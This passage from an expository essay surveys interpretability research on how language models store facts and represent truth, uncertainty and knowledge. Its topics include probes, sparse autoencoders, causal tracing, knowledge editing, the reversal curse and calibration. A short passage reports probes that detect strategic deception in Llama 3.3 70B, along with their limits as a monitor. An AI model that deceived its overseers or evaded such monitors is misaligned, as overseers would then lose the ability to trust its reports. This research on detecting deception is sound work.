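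Ordinary probes have two practical drawbacks. To train one, someone has to know which propositions are true, which is easy for an Othello board but hard for most facts about the world. Each proposition also needs its own probe, so covering which of 50 countries each of 100 people lives in would take 5,000 probes.

Feng and colleagues (2024) reduced the second problem by probing for the parts. One probe detects names, another detects countries, and a *binding probe* works out which name goes with which country. From these, a *propositional probe* assembles results such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The method builds on work by Feng and Steinhardt (2023), who found that when a network binds two patterns, they share values in a particular part of the activations, the *binding subspace*. In a simplified picture, each pattern carries a tag:

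```
Greg:  tag 1      Italy:  tag 1
Ana:   tag 2      Peru:   tag 2
```

Swapping the tags on Italy and Peru would put Greg in Peru and Ana in Italy. Tags resolve the confusion between the tower and the Colosseum without a tensor product, but a shared tag shows only that two things go together. That is enough for people and countries, because a person can live in a country but a country cannot live in a person. For "John loves Mary", the network would also need a way to mark who loves whom.

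All these probes read activations, not weights. If a story puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a probe might correctly decode in(EiffelTower, Rome), but this would not show whether the network also has a standing belief that the real tower is in Paris.

### From concepts to a log of thoughts

Probes can find only what someone has decided to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* can turn up features that nobody had in mind. It is a small network that takes another network's activations as input and learns to reproduce them as output. Its middle layer has a very large number of units, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one input. The original activations then become approximately a sum of a few *directions*, one for each active unit:

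```
hidden state  ≈  a₁ × direction 1  +  a₂ × direction 2  +  ...
```

Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a leading language model at the time. Chalmers puts the size of each hidden state at somewhat over 10,000 numbers. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time. Just under half the units seemed to have an understandable meaning, though Claude itself interpreted them. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But other bridges could also activate the unit. The researchers also found units for only just over half of London's 32 boroughs.

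Most of these features seem to represent concepts. Some may represent propositions, such as the claim that a piece of code is unsafe, and others may correspond to traits of the model's behaviour. For example, a sycophancy feature might be active because the model is flattering someone, without representing the idea of flattery.

An autoencoder could not plausibly have a unit for every proposition. Just 6,000 objects and 6,000 places yield 36 million propositions of the form "x is in y", more than the autoencoder's 34 million units. It therefore has the same problem as Fodor and Pylyshyn's feature sets. A list of active features that includes the tower, the Colosseum, Paris and Rome does not specify which building is in which city. Chalmers suggests combining autoencoders with binding probes, but thinks much work remains.

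Identifying the proposition would still leave the attitude. Chalmers calls the whole project *propositional interpretability*, and its goal is the thought log. A log for a model discussing the tower might look like this:

```
Goal:                     I answer the user's question about Rome.
Judge (credence 0.99):    The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
Suppose:                  The Eiffel Tower is in Rome.
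Judge (credence 0.95):    If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is in Italy.
```

Such a log could not be complete, because a system's beliefs, like an AGM belief set, arguably include the endless consequences of what it believes. Chalmers proposes limiting the log to active judgements, or letting a user search for attitudes that meet some condition. Some of a system's propositions might also not translate well into a human language.

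Existing methods work better for belief-like attitudes than for others. A researcher can train a probe to detect whether there is a black tile on e4 because the answer can be checked against the board, but there is no such simple way to check whether a network has a certain goal. Probes that test whether a model treats a statement as true measure a belief-like attitude more directly than board probes do.

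The intermediate steps that reasoning models write before answering are an unreliable thought log. The steps are sentences, and some state goals or probabilities, but Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that such written reasoning often gave false reasons for a model's answer. It can also leave out attitudes that affected the answer.

### What it means to encode a sentence

Researchers in *neurosymbolic* computation, which combines neural networks with symbolic systems, often start with a set of sentences and ask whether a network encodes them, whereas probing starts with a trained network and looks for propositions in it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, give a general definition of encoding that requires a mapping from each state of the network to information about which sentences are true. The network encodes a knowledge base if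 the states it settles into, taken together, give the knowledge base's *models*, the assignments of true and false that make all its sentences true.

Their opening example has four units, which can be on (1) or off (0). With sentences about the tower in place of their letters, the knowledge base is:

```
The tower is in France if it is in Paris.
The tower is in France if it is in Lyon.
The tower is in Paris.
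```

The units for Paris and Lyon both feed a hidden unit, which feeds the unit for France. Every connection has weight 1. Each unit turns on if its weighted input plus its bias is at least 0. The bias is 1 for Paris and −1 for the other three units. The network then corrects itself from a wrong starting state:

| | In Paris | In Lyon | Hidden | In France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
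| After one update | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After two updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After three updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last state is stable and matches the conclusions that a logic program would draw from the three sentences. Changing the bias on Paris from 1 to −1 withdraws the claim. Three updates later, "in France" is also off because nothing supports it any longer. This small network therefore does what a truth maintenance system does, and each sentence has its own unit that someone could label, but a person designed the network that way.

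Nobody has supplied the mapping for a trained network. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) warn that without some principled restriction on the mapping, every network represents all possible logical knowledge. For example, someone could declare that the final state in the table means "the tower is in Rome". They want the mapping to fit the data that the network learns from, and the encoded knowledge to help the network learn, but they say that no general set of conditions yet guarantees either.

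Some constraints hold regardless of a network's weights. If a network's last step always selects exactly one label from a list of cities, the network encodes the rule that the Eiffel Tower is in exactly one of those cities. A language model that always picks the most likely token also selects exactly one option, but its choice does not imply that the other options are wrong, because "Paris" and "France" can both correctly follow "The Eiffel Tower is in".

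People can also build knowledge into a network by setting its weights directly in a way that provably encodes it, though further training can erase it. They can instead add a penalty to the training loss whenever an output breaks a rule. The rule then keeps influencing training, but the network may fit both the rule and the data only partly, or satisfy the rule under an interpretation that nobody intended.

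In a few cases, the match between networks and logic is exact. A *Hopfield network* settles into states that are low points of a quantity called its energy, and every such energy function corresponds to a knowledge base in *penalty logic*, where each sentence carries a number for the strength of the evidence. An interpretation that makes a sentence false incurs that number as a penalty, and the models are the interpretations with the lowest total. Suppose the rule about places inside places is beyond doubt, and the other sentences have these weights:

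| Sentence | Penalty for giving it up |
|---|---|
| The tower is in Paris | 3 |
| Paris is in France | 10 |
| The tower is not in France | 5 |

Dropping "the tower is in Paris" restores consistency and gives up the least weight. If the weight on "the tower is not in France" were 2, rejecting the new claim would give up the least weight, but AGM's Success postulate forbids that. These weights serve as an entrenchment ordering, and for this class of network they can in principle be recovered from the connections. The network may stop at a low point that is not the lowest, and so fail to find the best interpretation.

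d'Avila Garcez and Odense list a similar equivalence between transformers and a form of first-order logic. They caution that proving that a translation exists does not necessarily provide a way to carry it out. Nor would the translation have to mention the tower. A formula can describe a transformer's computation exactly by referring to tokens and their positions, and so specify when the model outputs "Paris" without containing any sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is.

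## Where a network stores facts

Probes and sparse autoencoders read activations, but a language model must store what it has learned about the Eiffel Tower in its weights. The simplest account of how one set of weights can hold many facts is the *associative memory*, an idea from the early 1970s.

### A grid of weights as a memory

An associative memory stores each fact as a pair of patterns, a *key* for the subject and a *value* for the attribute. For "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the key k is the pattern for the tower and the value v is the pattern for Paris. As in Smolensky's method, their tensor product is a grid of numbers, written v kᵀ. The weights W are the sum of the grids for all the facts:

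```
W  =  v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + ...  =  Σ v kᵀ
```

To recall a fact, the network multiplies W by a key. Every stored value comes back, scaled by how far its own key overlaps with the one in use. To get the overlap, multiply the two keys number by number and add up the results. Suppose the tower has the key (1, 0) and the value v₁, for Paris, while the Colosseum has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value v₂, for Rome. Each key has an overlap of 1 with itself, and the two keys have an overlap of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 with each other:

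```
recall with the tower's key:        v₁ + 0.6 v₂
recall with the Colosseum's key:    0.6 v₁ + v₂
```

The two facts interfere because their keys overlap. This may not cause an error, since the network only has to give the right city the highest score. If Paris is (1, 0) and Rome is (0, 1), the tower's key returns (1, 0.6), and Paris scores highest. But if the network then stores that the Pantheon is in Rome, under the key (0.8, 0.6), the tower's key returns v₁ + 0.6v₂ + 0.8v₂, or (1, 1.4), and the network wrongly places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Adding a line about the Pantheon to a symbolic knowledge base would not change the line about the tower.

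Orthogonal keys would prevent interference, but there can be only d of them if each key has d numbers. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that with random, slightly overlapping keys, the number of facts a memory can store grows almost in proportion to its number of weights, which is d². The proof requires every fact to have a different value. When facts share values, as the Colosseum and the Pantheon do, the capacity of this kind of memory can fall to about d facts.

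*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives an exact limit for large memories. If each key has d numbers, p facts fit when p log p is at most d²/2. With d = 1,000 and a million weights, that is about 46,000 facts, compared with 1,000 for orthogonal keys.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

About two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the formula for such a layer is almost the same as the formula for a memory:

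```
output  =  sum over hidden units i of   f(x · kᵢ) × vᵢ
```

Here x is the incoming hidden state. The weights leading into hidden unit i are its key, and the weights leading out are its value. The function f turns negative overlaps between x and a key into zero, so a unit contributes only when the input resembles its key.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model. They collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most, and graduate students looked for patterns in them, finding at least one for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they were more often about meaning, and one key responded to text about television shows.

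The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the next word a value ranked highest matched the word that followed the example that most activated its key in up to 3.5% of cases. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, so the link is real, but most values did not simply store the next word. A typical input also activated hundreds of units per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual unit. So even if each unit is a memory, a fact need not be stored in any single one.

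Meng and colleagues instead treated the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as the W of an associative memory, and the activations of all the layer's hidden units together as the key. On this view, a fact can involve the whole matrix, as the tower does in the sum above.

### Causal tracing

To find which layers matter for a particular fact, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing. With the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and some invented probabilities, it works like this:

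1. *Clean run.* The model processes the prompt and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90. The experimenter records every hidden state.
2. *Corrupted run.* The experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower" before they enter the first layer. The probability of "Paris" drops to 0.02.
3. *Restored run.* The experimenter repeats the corrupted run but replaces one hidden state, for example the one for "Tower" at layer 15, with its clean version. The rest of the computation continues from there, and the probability rises to 0.40.

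The restored state's effect is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38. Repeating the third step for every token and layer shows which states carry the information the noise removed.

Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state could recover 8.7 of them. As expected, the last layers were important at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer. More surprisingly, the middle layers were also important at the last token of the subject, which here is "Tower". Most of the effect there came from feed-forward layers, which peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

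The states at "Tower" cannot depend on "is in", because those words come later. The middle layers at "Tower" therefore cannot be responding to a question about location. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers add whatever the model associates with the tower, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

A restored state might contain information that an earlier layer's weights added. To test the role of the middle layers, Meng and colleagues restored states while holding the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, which suggests that those states matter mainly as input to the feed-forward layers above them. They also rewrote single facts by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer, and on average this worked best in the middle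 layers too.

### Does tracing find where a fact is?

Tracing and editing results can agree on average but disagree for individual facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. If tracing locates a fact, editing that fact should work best at the layer tracing identifies.

Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not predict where edits would succeed. At layer 6, the usual layer for edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Average success scores were above 96% in every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, but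 tracing was hardly any better at predicting those results.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a transformer builds up information gradually over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. On this account, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. They still think that tracing shows where a model's hidden states carry a fact, but they distinguish this from where to edit it. In a knowledge base the two locations are the same, because a program reads and rewrites a sentence at the same address. They tested only simple facts, in models of up to 6 billion weights, and caution that larger models may differ.

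Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, question whether such methods locate facts. Dai and colleagues (2022) had claimed to trace individual facts to two to five "knowledge neurons", hidden units in the feed-forward layers. When Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, they found one unit for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those".

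Switching off the plural unit made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns though it can describe a singular one ("scattered rioting"). The unit seemed to follow which words appear together rather than the rule of grammar. Switching off such units also had little effect, reversing at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form.

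Niu and colleagues then tested the weight edits. After an edit changed the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" and a dentist for "tooth pain". The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which affect the choice of words but do not amount to knowledge.

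The toothache result is better evidence about the edit than about the original model. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a dentist for "toothache", "tooth pain" and even "odontalgia", so what it had learned in training did extend across wordings. The edit failed to reproduce that. These tests do not show whether the model had stored the advice separately for each wording or once, in a form that the edit did not reach.

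### How much a network can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage using invented people, so that they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each birth date was one of 67,200 possible dates, which takes about 16 bits to specify. The birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer together take about 47 bits per person, not counting the name. A sixth attribute, the city where the person worked, added no information because the employer determined it.

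The models stored about 2 bits per weight after training on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per weight after 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Picking the tower's city from a list of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, the capacity of five weights, although the fact need not be stored in any particular five.

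Models with no feed-forward layers also came close to 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures. Nichani and colleagues similarly proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts in either its attention weights or its feed-forward weights. The peak that Meng and colleagues found therefore describes where training put facts in their models, though a transformer can store them elsewhere.

Useless text in the training data takes up a network's capacity. When only one training token in eight came from useful text, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures as they did without the useless text. Starting every useful passage with the same special token, much like putting "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia paragraph, raised this to half, even without any explanation of what the token meant. A source label in the training text can therefore affect which facts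 a network stores, though this does not mean that the network can later report each fact's source.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, reported a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 (2¹¹) possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured memorisation by how much the trained model could shorten a description of the data. This reduction grew with the size of the dataset, then levelled off when the model was full. On ordinary text, full models began to rely more on general patterns and less on details of individual passages.

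Several differences could explain the gap between 2 and 3.6. Random sequences required only memorisation, whereas the biographies also required the models to learn English sentences and connect each attribute with a name. Repetition may matter as well. By Morris and colleagues' figures, about 5,000 sequences would fill a model with a million weights, and training would repeat each one roughly 400,000 times. No experiment has separated these possible causes.

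*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, but that range may be too narrow. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach, using random labels instead of random sequences, and measured only 0.78 bits per weight. These figures are capacities for particular kinds of data, not constants for all transformers.

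A stored fact is also of little use if the network cannot retrieve it to answer a question. Allen-Zhu and Li used 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffled the sentences, which allows about 11 trillion versions of each biography. They say that the network can then answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" and does more than recall the text word for word.

Varied wording matters because it makes the name the only reliable clue to each attribute. If every copy of a biography were identical, a network could learn to predict the employer from the preceding sentence without connecting the employer to the name. The employer would still count towards the stored bits, but a question that mentioned only the name might not retrieve it.

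### Facts that work in one direction

A database row can be searched from either end:

```
building         city
Eiffel Tower     Paris
Colosseum        Rome

city where building = Eiffel Tower     →   Paris
building where city = Paris            →   Eiffel Tower
```

Language models often cannot reverse a fact stored in their weights. A model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", a problem Berglund and colleagues named the *reversal curse* in 2023. Meng and colleagues had already noticed it when editing facts in a model. They needed separate edits for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

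An associative memory shows how this can happen. With only the tower and the Colosseum stored, the weights and their two uses are:

```
W  =  | 1     0   |
      | 0.6   0.8 |

forwards:    W × tower's key (1, 0)     =  (1, 0.6)   closest to Paris
backwards:   Paris (1, 0) × W           =  (1, 0)     the tower's key
```

The weights contain the information needed to get from Paris back to the tower, and a person could extract it by hand. But the network only multiplies in the forward direction, so it needs a second association, with Paris as the key. Hinton's family network, which had two unrelated codes for Jennifer, had much the same limitation.

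Some reversed sentences are unfair tests. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B may not give a valid inverse. "The Eiffel Tower is a landmark" does not imply "A landmark is the Eiffel Tower", so a model that rejects the second sentence is correct.

More recent experiments suggest that the reversal curse comes mainly from the order of words in training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled sets of facts to separate the effect of word order from that of the meaning of inverse relations, and found that the models' errors did not come from a failure to understand the inverses. When training presented facts in both orders, the models were almost equally accurate in both directions. The curse is also weaker in language models that do not generate text strictly from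 left to right. Famous facts appear on the web in both orders, so the curse should mostly affect facts that few people have written down. It persists in standard training, and researchers were still proposing remedies in 2026, as in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026).

### Two facts in a row

A symbolic system combines "the tower is in Paris" with "Paris is in France" by applying a rule, and a database can do it by joining two tables. A language model that answers immediately has to do it in a single pass through its layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes such questions as one function applied to the result of another:

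```
country(city(Eiffel Tower))  =  country(Paris)  =  France
```

Paris is the *bridge entity*, which the question does not mention. A correct answer does not prove that the model used Paris as an intermediate step, because many guidebooks say that the tower is in France, and the model may have learned this directly from such text.

Press and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often fail such questions even when they can answer both parts separately. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) summarises work from 2024 suggesting that, when models succeed, the earlier layers find the bridge entity and the later layers use it to find the answer. The location of a fact therefore matters. If a model stored "Paris is in France" only in its first few layers, but worked out "Paris" only halfway through its layers, the computation would have passed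 the layers holding the second fact before it could use that fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related failure, in which a model finds the right bridge entity but its later layers often do not use it.

A model that first writes "The tower is in Paris" avoids the difficulty, because "Paris" is then part of its input and goes through every layer.

The associative account may also be incomplete. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes networks that memorised the individual links of a graph and could then find whole paths through it. This is hard to explain if each link is a separate lookup. The networks had arranged their patterns for the points to reflect the graph's structure. If a language model arranged its patterns for the tower, Paris and France this way, it might get from the tower to France in one step.

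Networks do not seem to develop this arrangement every time it would help. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested networks on invented facts, using questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them, and so did a *looped* transformer, which runs its layers more than once and so can use any stored fact on a later pass.

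Zhang and Chen then designed looped networks that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as an input token, much as if the model had written it down. Two of their three designs answered almost every question, but only when training rewarded the final answer alone. When the networks had to predict every token, as language models do, their accuracy rose and then fell again. They failed at the second step while they could still recall both facts.

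## Reading epistemic status from a trained network

A language model that predicts text well may learn something like the labels "reported" and "uncertain", even though training doesn't supply them. This is because what people write next often depends on whether a claim is true, who made it and how sure they are.

A symbolic system can mark such things in a few characters. Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, describes two ways of storing uncertainty: a sentence paired with a number, ⟨p, 0.8⟩, or a question, ?p, which the system keeps when it can derive neither p nor its opposite. Together with the labels and justifications of a truth maintenance system, that gives five things to look for in a network:

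| Status | What a symbolic system can store | What researchers look for in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Held true | the label IN on a node | a pattern in the activations that separates true statements from false ones |
| Degree of certainty | ⟨p, 0.8⟩ | token probabilities, or a confidence that the model states |
| Open question | ?p | a signal that the model does not recognise the subject |
| Whose claim | a source or a context | a sign that the model is speaking for somebody else |
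| Support | a justification that lists other nodes | the steps that led to an answer |

Rosa adds that a label counts as uncertainty only if it has the right effects. A system that stores ⟨p, 0.9⟩ should give not-p a credence of 0.1. If it gives not-p a credence of 1, the 0.9 does not represent uncertainty about p. The same test applies to any label a researcher finds in a network.

### Held true or false

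To train a truth probe, a researcher collects statements that people have marked true or false, runs the model on each one, and records the hidden state at the last token of some layer. The simplest linear probe needs only two averages:

```
direction  =  average state for true statements − average state for false ones
score      =  direction · state of a new statement
```

The dot stands for the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. With suitably centred states, a positive score means "true". The important test uses statements on a topic missing from the training set, because a probe trained only on statements about cities might have learned which names go with which countries.

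Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a small neural network as the probe and reported 71% to 83% accuracy on topics it was not trained on. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the difference of averages. They also found that shifting the model's hidden states along the resulting direction made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

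Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that earlier probes failed on something very basic. Probes that had learned from ordinary statements often did no better than guessing on the same statements with "not" in them, and sometimes did worse. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation. They found two relevant directions in several models, one that follows the truth of the sentence and one that reverses when the sentence contains a negation. Suppose each state has just two numbers, one for each direction:

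| Statement | State | Score after training on the first two rows | Score after training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Paris (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| The tower is in Rome (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| The tower is not in Rome (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| The tower is not in Paris (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe's direction is (2, 4), so it relies mostly on the second number. That number is positive whenever the tower and Paris appear together, with or without "not", so the probe gets both negated statements wrong. Training on all four statements gives the direction (2, 0), which gets all four right. A classifier that used both directions they found was 94% accurate on simple statements.

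Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human labels. They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1 and are far from 0.5:

```
loss  =  (p_yes + p_no − 1)²  +  min(p_yes, p_no)²
```

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But features other than truth can also give a low loss. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) added one of two irrelevant words to each question, and methods of this kind often sorted the questions by the added word.

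Human labels have problems too. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that a data set used by Marks and Tegmark labels "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" as true, although people disagree about what the phrase means. And if the true statements in a training set are all widely believed and the false ones are not, a probe could learn to detect popular opinion rather than truth.

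Accuracy alone therefore cannot show that a probe has found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to a reasonable degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should be well informed.
- *Coherence*: its values fit together, so that "in Paris" and "not in Paris" do not both come out true.
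- *Uniformity*: the same kind of state does the job for towers, chemistry and history.
- *Use*: the model relies on it in producing its output.

Marks and Tegmark's experiment, which shifted hidden states, provides evidence of use, and tests on unseen topics provide evidence of accuracy and uniformity. Coherence is harder to establish because it involves "and", "or" and "if" as well as "not". A probe that passes tests on statements paired with their negations might still give a conjunction a higher score than either of its parts.

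Some of the best recent figures come from the slightly different task of detecting deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes to tell honest responses from deceptive ones in Llama 3.3 70B. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence. The result also concerns only insincerity, so it doesn't show that a probe can detect when a model is sincere but wrong.

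Even a perfect truth probe could only score the statements it is given, whereas a program can list every node that a truth maintenance system labels IN.

### Words that an activation is disposed to produce

A truth probe looks for one label that the researcher chose in advance. The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead lists the words that a hidden state makes the model likely to produce, now or later. It does this by estimating how a small change in a hidden state h at layer l would alter the hidden states in the final layer, where the model chooses its words:

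```
J_l      =  average of  ∂(final state at this or a later token) / ∂(state at layer l)
lens(h)  =  softmax( W × norm( J_l × h ) )
```

The derivative is a grid of numbers that gives the effect of each number in h on each number in the final state. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these grids over token positions and a thousand ordinary texts to get one grid per layer. The averaging is meant to separate what a state generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses it in one particular text. To read a state, they multiply it by the grid for its layer and then apply the model's usual last steps, which rescale the result ("norm"), compute a score for every token in the vocabulary (W), and turn the scores into probabilities (softmax).

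An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out J_l and so assumes that all layers encode information in the same way. It agrees closely with the Jacobian lens in the last few layers but is less reliable in earlier layers.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The lens can express only part of the model's representations of various concepts, accounting for 6% to 7% of their variation. Swapping only that part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

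The lens readings most relevant to epistemic status are evaluative words. When the researchers forced the model to begin with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, words like "false" and "although" appeared in the lens. Across such errors and a related set of controls, the model went on to defend the forced answer only 3% of the time. When the search results were fabricated, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection" even when the model's answer did not contain them.

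However, a word's appearance in the lens does not establish that the model holds a belief. When the model was told not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying a sentence, words for the bridge still appeared in the lens. The lens also gives only a list of single tokens, so a reading that contained "Paris", "Rome" and "false" would not show which claim was false.

A word's absence from the lens is also weak evidence that the model isn't using the property it names. When the model continued a passage written in the past tense, it chose suitable verbs, but "past" did not appear in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place, though the model had used the property in both cases. A network could likewise treat a claim as doubtful without any word for doubt appearing in the lens.

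Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the work but also asked outsiders to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### How certain the model is

A language model can express a credence in two ways. Asked where the Eiffel Tower is, it might give the answer "Paris" a probability of 0.8, or it might give the whole sentence "Paris, I am 80% sure" a probability close to 1. Hase and colleagues point out that the credences expressed in these two ways can differ. In the second case, the probability of "Paris" is also close to 1, so someone who looked only at token probabilities would think the model was certain.

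The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to change a model's credence, because raising the probability of "Paris" from 0.8 to 0.95 may not change the confidence the model then states. It is unclear which of the two expresses a given model's credence, since nobody has an independent record of that credence. Perhaps models express it through token probabilities after pretraining and through words after training to be helpful in conversation, but Hase and colleagues regard this as an open question.

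Token probabilities are also about text. If a model divides its probability between "Paris" and "the French capital", neither number is its credence that the tower is in Paris. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, deals with this by grouping answers that have the same meaning:

```
semantic entropy  =  − sum over meanings of  P(meaning) × ln P(meaning)
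```

Suppose a researcher samples ten answers, each worded differently. If all ten mean that the tower is in Paris, the entropy over meanings is 0. If six mean Paris, three Lyon and one Rome, it is about 0.90. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30 in both cases.

In their tests, semantic entropy ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, against 69% for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. Semantic entropy cannot detect an error the model makes every time. For example, a model trained only on novels set in an alternative Rome could give the wrong answer "Rome" ten times out of ten, with an entropy of 0.

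Whichever channel supplies the numbers, they are *calibrated* if claims with a credence of 0.8 turn out to be true 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*:

```
error  =  sum over groups of  (share of all answers) × | accuracy − average confidence |
```

If a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% right, its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. A model can have a low error even if its confidence scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time could report 0.7 for every answer and have an error of zero.

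In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the calibration error of the model's token probabilities on a multiple-choice exam rose from 0.007 before its later training to 0.074 after it. Stated confidence has often been much less well calibrated. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to state their confidence in each answer to very hard questions, and found errors above 70% on a related measure. They had selected questions that leading models got wrong, which makes overconfidence look worse than it would on ordinary questions. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

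A number inside the network may also fail to influence the system around it. Rosa imagines a network that outputs a confidence of 0.85, connected to a program that treats anything above 0.8 as true and draws further conclusions as though there were no doubt. Rosa argues that the system as a whole is not uncertain at all, because the doubt has no effect on what it does. Similarly, a chatbot that always picks the most likely answer shows the same "Paris" whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

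### Known or unknown

Credences are assigned to candidate answers, but it is possible to understand a question without having any. Rosa gives the example of a schoolgirl who understands the question "What is the largest planet in the solar system?" but has not yet heard the name of any planet. A symbolic system can store the question itself, whereas the closest equivalent researchers have found in a network is a signal of whether the network recognises the question's subject.

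Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find "known" directions, active for names a model could recall facts about, and "unknown" directions, active for names it could not recall facts about. Both kinds worked across films, cities, songs and athletes. Strengthening an "unknown" direction made the model decline questions about famous people, while strengthening a "known" direction made it answer questions about people who did not exist.

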